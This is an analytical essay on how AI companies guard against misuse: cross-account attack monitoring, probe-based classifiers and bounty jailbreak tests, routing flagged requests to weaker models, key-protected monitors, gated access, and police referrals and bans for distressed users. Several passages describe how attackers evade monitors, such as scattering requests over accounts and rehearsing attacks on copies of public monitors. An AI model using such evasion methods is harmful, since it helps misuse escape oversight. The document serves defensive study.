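Each transcript in this benchmark is a single conversation, so the monitors did not have to find pieces of a task scattered over several weeks. One language model wrote all the agents' replies and simulated the tools they used. Pramod and colleagues caution that good results show nothing about how well a monitor would withstand a deliberate adversary.

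### What a safety summary would miss

The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May are closer to records of intent. A conversation prompts a summary only if it contains at least a faint sign of distress or harmful intent, and ChatGPT uses the summary only if a later conversation raises a serious concern.

A user who never says anything alarming can avoid detection because ChatGPT has no reason to write a summary of his first conversation or to look for one during the second. Similarly, if OpenAI used summaries to detect surprise parties, a woman who asked for a cake recipe would go unnoticed unless she revealed what the cake was for.

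AI companies also keep much broader records. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that, since June 2026, the company has kept all inputs to and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, with exceptions for some business customers. Anthropic explains that its classifiers can detect some attacks only by examining many requests together. OpenAI keeps logs of developers' use of its models for up to 30 days by default, to monitor abuse.

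The designs differ in what they need from the user before they keep anything:

| Record | What triggers it | What it keeps | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety summary | A sign of distress or harmful intent | A short factual note | A limited time, which OpenAI has not specified |
| Most suspicious requests | Any request, if it scores high enough | Up to 30 requests | Until more suspicious requests replace them |
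| Magnet's inventory | Any listed component the chatbot provides | A list of components | Permanently |
| Anthropic's retained traffic | Any use of the models covered | Full requests and answers | 30 days, or longer if flagged |

Of these, the safety summary is the most likely to miss a user who reveals nothing about his purpose. The buffer of suspicious requests could catch him if the pieces of his plan stood out from his other questions, and Magnet could if experts had listed what he was collecting. The retained traffic would contain all the evidence for a month, but a classifier or a person would still have to find it.

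The narrow scope of safety summaries benefits the people they were designed to help, because a short note reveals less about someone than a month of full conversations and is deleted after a while. Catching attackers who give no sign of trouble would require a different kind of safeguard, not just more notes, because OpenAI would have to record ordinary requests from people who had given no reason for concern.

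Isak and Dressman suggest that their method could be adapted to follow a vulnerable user whose condition is getting worse. The detector would track the state a user has "accumulated over time" instead of the components the user had obtained. A delusion or a crisis may develop over weeks without looking serious in any single conversation, and tracking it might let the company step in before the person came to harm.

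They have not tested this idea, and it would require changes to Magnet. The detector reads only the chatbot's answers, but a person's state of mind appears mainly in what the person writes. The inventory also never removes an entry, so a man who was sleepless and hopeless in March would still count as both in October, even if he had recovered.

### When the pieces are on different accounts

Both Magnet and the 2025 study by Brown and colleagues assume one account per attacker. If the woman planning the party had used one account to ask for the guest list and the cake and another to ask for the errand, the two inventories would have been 1100 and 0010, and neither would have reached three components.

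Brown and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that changing accounts costs money and may create new signs of suspicious activity. A phone-verified account can cost less than a dollar, so the money alone is a weak obstacle. Isak and Dressman propose tying the inventory to something harder to change than a user ID, such as a payment method or device. Their detector would then depend on how well the company could link accounts.

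AI companies have started looking for patterns across accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that examine a rolling window of a business customer's traffic, because sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system that looks for patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Neither announcement includes an error rate.

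Another approach is to link the requests and ignore who sent them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this in three steps:

1. A language model gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. Software compares its meaning with groups of earlier requests from all users, and adds it to the most similar group or starts a new one.
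3. If the request looks suspicious, or its group has gathered enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse.

The third step is slow, but few requests reach it, so about 99% of traffic had almost no delay. The method relies on the pieces of one attack having something in common, even when they come from different accounts.

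The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks at false alarm rates of 2.4% to 3.1%. A standard monitor that checked each conversation separately caught 75% at a similar false alarm rate. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, both did worse, with the new monitor catching 65.8% of attacks and the standard one 55% at a false alarm rate of 1.47%.

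Grouping requests therefore helps even when the attacker uses many accounts, but a third of attacks still got through at that setting. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 1.47% means refusing a request in about 400 harmless conversations. A more sensitive setting caught 85% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 4.3%, compared with 9% for the standard monitor to catch as many. The researchers also found that this advantage shrinks when the volume of harmless traffic is very large, and a popular chatbot surely has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

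The researchers tested the monitor against people trying to defeat it, which neither the Magnet study nor the October benchmark did. Six testers spent two months attacking successive versions through more than 1,000 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and how the monitor grouped their requests. The testers found ways to scatter an attack over several groups, so the researchers changed the monitor to check a set of related groups. The final version also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers kept reusing variations of the same prompt after switching accounts.

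Brown and colleagues concluded that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the pieces can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. Their monitor works best when an attack involves many related requests that it can group together, as a long cyberattack usually does, so it is less likely to catch someone who needs only two or three answers.

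## What do safeguards against biological and cyber misuse rely on instead?

AI companies' main safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks check what a person asks for and what the model is about to answer, whoever the person is. This lets companies withhold help even when the person hasn't revealed a plan. Other safeguards limit which model answers or who can use it. Each layer avoids some of the assumptions behind the safeguards for people in distress but has its own requirements.

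| Layer | What it no longer assumes | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on content | Users reveal their purpose, keep one account and accept a refusal | Dangerous content that the filter can recognise |
| Account monitoring and bans | Users reveal their purpose and accept the response | A way to link one person's accounts |
| Switch to a weaker model | Missing some cases is acceptable | A real difference in ability between the two models |
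| Gated access | Users describe themselves truthfully and keep one account | Approved users who are honest and keep their accounts secure |
| No general release | All five assumptions, as far as the public is concerned | No equally capable model elsewhere |

### Filters that ignore the user's story

If the intruder tells a chatbot that a hospital hired him and asks for a working exploit, a content filter can block the exploit whether or not the story is true. The filter works the same way on every account he opens, but it also blocks real security testers.

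Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about which content is harmful and which is allowed. Anthropic uses these rules to generate artificial training examples. When a new threat appears, its engineers can revise the rules and generate new examples, whereas a fraud team often has to wait for real attackers to supply them.

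That version added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a successor that reads each answer together with the request, because an answer may look harmless on its own. The successor does this in two stages to save computing.

### A cheap check, then a careful one

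The first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal workings. As Claude writes each *token* (a word or part of a word), it computes a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p* = *σ*(*W* · *ψ<sub>t</sub>* + *b*)

Here *ψ<sub>t</sub>* is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example based on Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

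Training the probe is harder than running it, because the training labels apply to whole exchanges but the probe has to judge an exchange while Claude is still writing. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns dangerous, ordinary training would teach the probe to give that opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave more weight in training to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. Each place's weight is proportional to *e<sup>z</sup>*, where *z* is the probe's score (before *σ* converts it) averaged over 16 tokens. If the scores at three places are −3, 0 and 3, the last gets 95% of the weight and the first 0.2%. The averaging also keeps a single odd word from causing the probe to flag a whole answer.

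If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The two parts work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The first stage can also have a low threshold for flagging, since a false alarm only leads to a second check.

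Anthropic tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Out of every million requests, about 55,000 went to the second stage and 500 ended in a refusal verdict. This 0.05% rate is much lower than the 2025 system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073%, so the newer design accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The average refusal rate probably understates the burden on scientists, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

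### Paying people to defeat the filter

Anthropic tested four designs by offering rewards to people who could get past them. The testers looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a field. Their eight questions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many items on a marking scheme as an unguarded model's answer did. In the table, a method counts as a serious breach if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

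| Design | Attempts | Serious breaches | Breaches per million attempts | Computing cost, older design = 100% | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

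The final design clearly uses much less compute. Its gain in security is less certain because testing found only one breach in 198,000 attempts. If the design were as easy to breach as the older one, and breaches came at random, that many attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, but there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. If it were only as secure as the pair of classifiers in the third row, that chance would be about 48%.

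The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. The one serious breach took 30 hours to find, and no method got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. At an assumed $100 an hour, all the testing would have cost about $174,000, and the 30 hours that led to the breach would have cost $3,000. Even $3,000 is far more than the price of a new account. But an attacker who learns the method from someone else avoids both costs, and can use it until the company discovers it and updates the filter.

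People paid to look for breaches may also be less skilled than the best attackers. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the pair of classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

OpenAI's published tests of self-harm safeguards instead estimate how often a model gives an acceptable answer in difficult conversations. Even its GPT-6 Astra tests, which use adversarial simulated users, produce an average. In 2025, OpenAI reported an increase from 77% to 91% in acceptable answers about self-harm, which could help many people in a crisis. But a filter that blocked 91% of independent attempts at misuse would still give someone who tried ten times a 61% chance of succeeding at least once. For this reason, Anthropic's testers could keep trying and learn from each failure, and the results include the time to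 the first breach.

Self-harm safeguards could benefit from some of this testing too. A few vulnerable users do try to get around them, such as teenagers who give a false date of birth. An average over all users, most of whom don't try, may hide how easily these few succeed.

### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request, a company can pass it to a less capable model instead of refusing. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5 in June. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered and the user received a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

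False alarms do less harm when a weaker model can still give a nurse who asks about an infection a competent answer. The company can therefore stop many more harmless requests to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the harmless requests that it deliberately stops a "safety margin". The margin can also limit jailbreaks, because one that gets only slightly past the filter may reach only these harmless requests.

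Anthropic initially set the margin so wide in biology that almost every question triggered the switch. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

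Professional biologists gained less because Fable 5 continued to pass questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and said it kept the restriction because dangerous and useful work can look the same. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A filter that doesn't consider the user's purpose can't distinguish that project from an attempt to make a poison.

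The burden on science as a whole may be much smaller. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks in which the safeguards intervened. The 0.7-point gap suggests that they seldom interfere with this kind of work, though that doesn't help virologists whose work they do interfere with.

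### Three days after launch

Before the launch, testers in an external reward programme spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but the British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. An outside partner sent the model single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them.

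Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case produce code that exploited a flaw. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the American government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls.

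Anthropic argued that the bypass had reached only the safety margin. In its tests, many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the comparison is relevant because a bypass adds little danger if it gives attackers only what they could get elsewhere.

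Anthropic trained another classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The change therefore inconvenienced some honest users, as happened when Facebook accepted a higher false alarm rate to respond to spam faster.

Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others can find it. By this standard, a filter that often fails on trivial requests could be safer than one whose rare failures are complete.

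The scale also shows a weakness in switching to another model, which protects people only while that model is much less dangerous. Anthropic's weaker models are improving quickly. Opus 5.5 is a newer model of the class that Fable 5 used as its substitute. On three tests in Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 without safeguards did better than the restricted Mythos 5.1.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
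|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Protein design | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Opus 5.5 therefore needs strong safeguards of its own, and security teams now have to apply for its advanced cyber abilities too.

### Monitors that attackers can't rehearse against

Anthropic also looks for patterns after exchanges end and bans accounts. A ban doesn't depend on the user's cooperation, and the evidence can come from behaviour the user didn't mean to reveal. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide) describes a researcher who used an automatically generated account to reach Claude from an unsupported region through virtual infrastructure in the United States. Account monitoring depends more than the other layers on linking accounts, which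 remains difficult.

A monitor can work silently, so an attacker doesn't learn from it as he does from a refusal. But some companies use publicly available monitoring models, and anyone can run an identical copy. An attacker can test requests against his own copy until he finds one that it misses, and the company will never see his failed attempts.

Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, propose giving each monitor a secret key. The key generates a random direction *w* in the space of the model's activations. The company then trains the model slightly further, so that its activations *h* point towards *w* when an answer breaks the rules and away from it when the answer is harmless. The monitor measures the angle between the two:

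similarity = (*h* · *w*) / (‖*h*‖ ‖*w*‖)

A value near 1 means the two directions point the same way, and a value near 0 means they are almost unrelated. An attacker who knows the whole method but lacks the key can only build a copy of the monitor with a different direction. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so success against the copy is weak evidence that an attack will work against the real monitor.

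Aremu and colleagues set all the monitors to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless answers. Attacks rehearsed on a copy evaded every ordinary monitor at least 79% of the time, and adding a secret key more than halved the evasion rate. But even when attackers hadn't rehearsed, the monitor with the secret key missed between 34% and 68% of harmful answers, depending on the family of attack. It did better than the alternatives on three of the four families. A 1% false alarm rate would also mean 10,000 false alarms per million harmless answers, too many for a company with a popular chatbot to review by hand.

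The experiment assumed that attackers never learn the monitor's verdict. If a company blocked every answer the monitor flagged, it would reveal those verdicts to attackers. The method therefore suits delayed review, like Instagram's removal of purchased follows, although by then the attacker already has the answer.

### Approved users and withheld models

A hospital's security team needs some of the same help that a filter blocks for intruders. Under *gated access*, a company vets people or organisations and relaxes the filter for those it approves. An intruder then has to get through an application instead of just claiming in a prompt that someone hired him. If the company rejects or bans him, a new account gives him only the filtered model, so cycling through accounts helps him much less.

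Anthropic began with limited access in April 2026, when Project Glasswing gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. It later announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. By November, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 through two schemes, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a similar scheme.

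Approved users can still face some restrictions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to let selected biologists use the model without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters still on. If one of them was dishonest, or a thief took over the account, the damage would be limited to biology and chemistry. Anthropic also keeps the traffic of Mythos users for 30 days by default, so they are still subject to monitoring after approval.

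Attackers could still pass the checks, since a state weapons programme could presumably supply good references. They could also steal an approved account, which is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Jailbreak tests don't measure these risks, because an impostor would attack the application process and a thief would go after an approved user's password. A thorough test would have to include people trying to get approved fraudulently and to steal approved accounts.

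Withholding a model from general release goes further because ordinary users can't access it, so the company doesn't need to detect or identify those who would misuse it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

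*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains Anthropic's recent steps. Amodei, who runs the company, thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to manage the risks. He argues that whether someone can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Anthropic's pause suggests that it doesn't yet consider its safety and security measures strong enough for the next models. The pause also keeps those models from everyone who would have used them harmlessly, and it doesn't affect models that are already available, including other companies'.

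### Delay and open models

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users". He considers safeguards modestly effective on models that a company hosts, with attackers and defenders in a continuing arms race. One reason is that AI models are unpredictable. A model may behave well on one request and badly on an almost identical one, so testing cannot cover everything an attacker might try.

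His other reason is that attackers can use *open-weight models*. The developers of these models publish their weights, the numbers that make up a model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy and train it further. The developer has no account to ban and no record of conversations to examine. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can't stop someone with a copy from training it again. Every layer in the table at the start of this section requires a company to control the user's access to the model.

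In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and expects that someone will eventually find universal ones. It aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to detect and shut down the successful ones quickly. If finding a method takes a month and the company blocks it within a day of its first use, a criminal group that needs thousands of answers gets little for its work, but someone who needs a single answer may still get it that day.

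Rescorla and Anthropic therefore disagree mainly about how much it is worth to delay an attacker, and less about whether safeguards can fail. The value of a delay depends on how soon the attacker can get the same help from an open model. Rescorla says the best Chinese models, which include the leading open ones, have historically been about six months to a year behind the leaders, though some recent ones are competitive on some tasks. The June comparison with Kimi K2.7 supports both sides. It suggests that the bypass of Fable 5 did little harm, as Anthropic says, and also that an attacker could already get this particular help from a model without Anthropic's safeguards.

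A six-month delay could be valuable in cybersecurity because the organisations in Project Glasswing can use a restricted model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. Those repairs last on every computer that receives the update. Biology offers fewer such repairs, since developing a new vaccine or improving disease surveillance usually takes longer than six months. A delay still shortens the time attackers have the biological capability, but defenders can do less during that delay.

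Rescorla concludes that policy should concentrate on the consequences of misuse, because some attackers will get capable models whatever the companies do. This is a good argument for defences outside the chatbot, such as controls on dangerous laboratory materials, but a weaker one against filters. The most capable open models need specialised hardware, and many of the people in the published misuse cases used monitored models without hiding what they were doing. A safeguard that stops only those people, and makes others spend weeks getting past it or wait for an open model, still prevents some attacks.

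## What happens to distressed users if one system also looks for attackers?

A content filter can withhold the same dangerous answer from a suicidal user and an attacker, but what the company does next depends on which one it thinks it is dealing with. A system that looks for both may give one the response meant for the other. A helpline number won't stop an attacker, and a ban could leave a suicidal user more alone. People may also say less about their distress if they think doing so could lead to a ban or a police visit.

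### How sure a company should be before it acts

Suppose a detector estimates the probability *p* that a user poses a real risk, to herself or to someone else. If the company acts and there was no risk, it does harm *C*. If the risk was real, acting prevents a loss *L*. Acting is worthwhile when the expected benefit, *pL*, exceeds the expected harm, (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

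The numbers below are only illustrative, because these harms have no common unit. They set *L* at 1,000 throughout.

| Response | Harm if there was no risk | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive message | 1 | 0.1% |
| Review by a person | 10 | 1% |
| Ban or police report | 200 | 17% |

The suicidal-planning detector in the earlier example had a precision of about 12%, which is far higher than needed to justify a supportive message but too low to justify a police report based on the alarm alone.

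*L* is the loss that the action prevents, which may be much less than the harm the user could do. A ban prevents little loss if the user can open another account in ten minutes. If the ban prevents a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, the company should be about 67% sure before imposing it.

For a biological attack, *L* could be vastly larger. If it were 1,000,000, a ban would make sense at any probability above 0.02%. A company might defend that threshold for requests about pathogens, but if it applied the same threshold to conversations about suicide, it would ban nearly everyone its detector flagged.

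The formula also leaves out people who hear what happened to someone else and decide to keep quiet. If each police report does them harm *D*, whether or not the report was right, the threshold becomes (*C* + *D*) / (*C* + *L*). If *D* is 300, a company should be at least 42% sure before it calls the police, up from 17%. The actual size of *D* depends on how much the fear of punishment discourages disclosure.

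### Fear of the response

Psychotherapy clients who hide suicidal thoughts often do so because they fear the consequences of telling. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020) reports on 66 such clients, 70% of whom cited unwanted practical consequences outside therapy. Their main fear was involuntary hospitalisation, which they thought could follow from even mild suicidal thoughts. Shame and embarrassment mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled.

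All 66 clients in the study had hidden their thoughts, so it can't show how common this fear is among clients in general. The researchers suspected that some clients had exaggerated ideas of what a therapist would do. If so, clearly explaining when therapists send people to hospital might encourage disclosure without any change in the rules.

Interviews in *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* support part of this explanation. The 26 patients interviewed had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no thoughts of self-harm on a questionnaire. Many said they weren't having such thoughts when they answered. Others feared the consequences of disclosure. One imagined handcuffs and sirens, and wondered whether the therapist would call his wife. Another was still paying for ambulance rides from earlier involuntary hospital stays.

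Whether people disclose may also depend on the listener's role. In *Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent*, 10.4% of participants disclosed to research assistants but only 5.6% to clinicians. Research assistants usually have less control over what happens to a patient, which could explain some of the gap, though the two roles also differ in other ways.

Fear of consequences differs from shame because a company partly controls the consequences. OpenAI's policy of not reporting self-harm cases to the police should make it easier for suicidal users to speak openly, but only if they know about it and believe it.

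### Laws that require therapists to warn

American states have tried a similar policy with therapists. In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student in California, told his psychologist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist had him detained, but a supervisor let him go, nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The state's supreme court then ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. According to *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), 29 states required therapists to warn or protect potential victims by 2026, and another 17 permitted it.

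These laws could save lives by alerting victims. They could also cost lives if patients hid violent thoughts that a therapist might have treated, or if therapists turned dangerous patients away. Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, compared homicide rates across states from 1981 to 2003 to find out which effect was larger. About 80% of the states changed their law in that period, at different times. The basic model was

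*h<sub>it</sub>* = *αm<sub>it</sub>* + *βd<sub>it</sub>* + *γX<sub>it</sub>* + *s<sub>i</sub>* + *y<sub>t</sub>* + *e<sub>it</sub>*.

Here *h* is the logarithm of the homicide rate in state *i* and year *t*. *m* is 1 if the state required warnings and 0 otherwise, and *d* is 1 if it merely allowed them. *X* covers other influences, such as unemployment and spending on police. *s* accounts for constant characteristics of each state, *y* accounts for anything that affected the whole country that year, and *e* is the error. The coefficient *α* shows whether homicides rose or fell in states that began to require warnings, compared with other states.

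They rose. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, estimates that mandatory laws increased the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5%.

States might have passed these laws because violence was already increasing, in which case the laws would only appear to cause it. Edwards found no similar effects on car theft, larceny or robbery. Many of the laws also came from judges deciding civil cases, who had little reason to respond to crime rates. The word "crime" appears only four times in their published opinions.

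Even so, there are reasons to doubt the 5% estimate. Crack cocaine spread during the same years, and Edwards acknowledged that good measures of its use were scarce. If crack reached states at different times, some of the increase attributed to the laws could be due to crack instead. The estimate was also higher in a January 2010 draft, at about 9%, according to the title of a blog post, *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010).

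The effect also seems large relative to the number of people these laws could influence. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share were similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. But the increase needn't come only from this group, since the laws may have kept other people from seeking treatment at all.

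Edwards did not test whether patients had become more secretive or therapists more selective. In one survey the thesis cites, 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. But therapists may overstate the damage because they dislike the legal risk these laws create.

Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with duty to warn laws, which concern patients' threats to other people, but no effect among adults. If the result is right, a policy aimed at dangerous patients harmed suicidal ones, perhaps because teenagers who feared a breach of confidence stopped confiding. The lack of an effect among adults is a reason for caution, because fear of exposure should have silenced some of them too.

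### Measuring the effect on chatbot users

The experiments on disclosure to computers compared machines with human listeners, so they don't show what happens when people learn that a chatbot company may call the police. Company totals of bans and police reports don't show this either.

A chatbot company could look for the effect in its own data. If newspapers in one country reported that the company had a user arrested, it could compare how often users there and in similar countries mentioned suicide before and after the story. A fall only in the country with the story would suggest that people had become more guarded, since an arrest is unlikely to make them less suicidal. If the share of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning fell from 0.15% to 0.12% worldwide, 270,000 fewer people a week would show signs that a safeguard could use.

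Therapists often explain the limits of confidentiality in advance, but many chatbot users may not know that staff can read their conversations. In October 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary" (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). Anthropic's software had flagged her chats, and an employee judged the threat credible. She now faces a felony charge.

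Anthropic could act because she wrote openly. But other people who use Claude as a diary can read about her arrest, and those with violent thoughts may then write less. Someone with suicidal thoughts may also write less if they don't know that the company treats suicidal and violent thoughts differently.

### When OpenAI contacts the police

OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 without telling the police. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the account. O'Leary wrote that the company had started refining the criteria with outside experts several months earlier, apparently before the attack.

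According to rules OpenAI set out in April 2026, reviewers refer a small number of flagged cases for deeper investigation, which rates the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

A good argument for the change is that people rarely write out a complete plan, and those hiding one have a reason to leave out the details the old rule relied on. But those details also helped reviewers distinguish a plan from an outburst. Without them, reviewers have to rely more on tone and on patterns across conversations, and will probably report more people who would never have hurt anyone.

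A loose standard can affect many people. A New York law requires mental health providers to report patients "likely" to engage in harm. This put about 75,000 people in a state database, according to an MDedge article critical of such laws.

OpenAI's standard is much narrower in practice. The company made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, or about one for every 4.5 million weekly users. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not publish how many led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report for early 2027, but has not promised specific figures on referrals or errors.

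After a referral from OpenAI, Brazilian authorities arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI cited the case as a success. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't tell from that material whether he had raised the violent ideas himself or was responding to the chatbot.

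### Objections from privacy and civil liberties

Lior favours a limited legal duty for AI companies to warn or protect people, but acknowledges serious objections to it. A broad duty could encourage companies to watch their users more closely, creating a store of intimate conversations that governments might collect and misuse. In some cases this could violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches in the United States. Violent language is common online, so there would be many false alarms. Even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and a company's reviewers have less information than therapists do.

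A broad duty could also discourage companies from monitoring conversations, because a company that never looks at them can't know about a threat. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness.

She argues that a duty to warn may be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, since software companies have weaker confidentiality obligations. That may be legally right, but the effect on what users disclose depends on how much privacy they expect. Someone who treats a chatbot as a diary may feel just as betrayed as a therapist's patient, whatever the terms of service allow.

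Critics also object that users can't find out what gets a conversation reported. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, notes that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks without publishing a threshold for either. Publishing a precise rule would help attackers stay just below it, but a company could publish its general standard. It could also state that it won't report people for suicidal thoughts alone, an assurance that would tell attackers little.

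### How often bans turn out to be wrong

Police reports are rare, but bans are not. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026:

| | Number | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 11.4 million | 100% |
| Appeals | 398,000 | 3.5% |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 42,000 | 0.4% |

About one appeal in nine or ten succeeded. Neither this rate nor the 0.4% measures the share of bans that were wrong, because many innocent people may not have appealed, and people who appealed probably had better cases than those who didn't. If every ban had been appealed and the same share of appeals had succeeded, Anthropic would have restored 1.2 million accounts.

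The totals also combine bans for very different reasons, including using Claude from an unsupported country, so they don't measure how often Anthropic bans someone in distress by mistake. Such a person may be less able than most to write an appeal, and may take the ban as one more rejection.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. The headline numbers in its *Trust & transparency* cover government requests and child safety, but not bans or appeals. European complaint data are in separate files, and the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions there.

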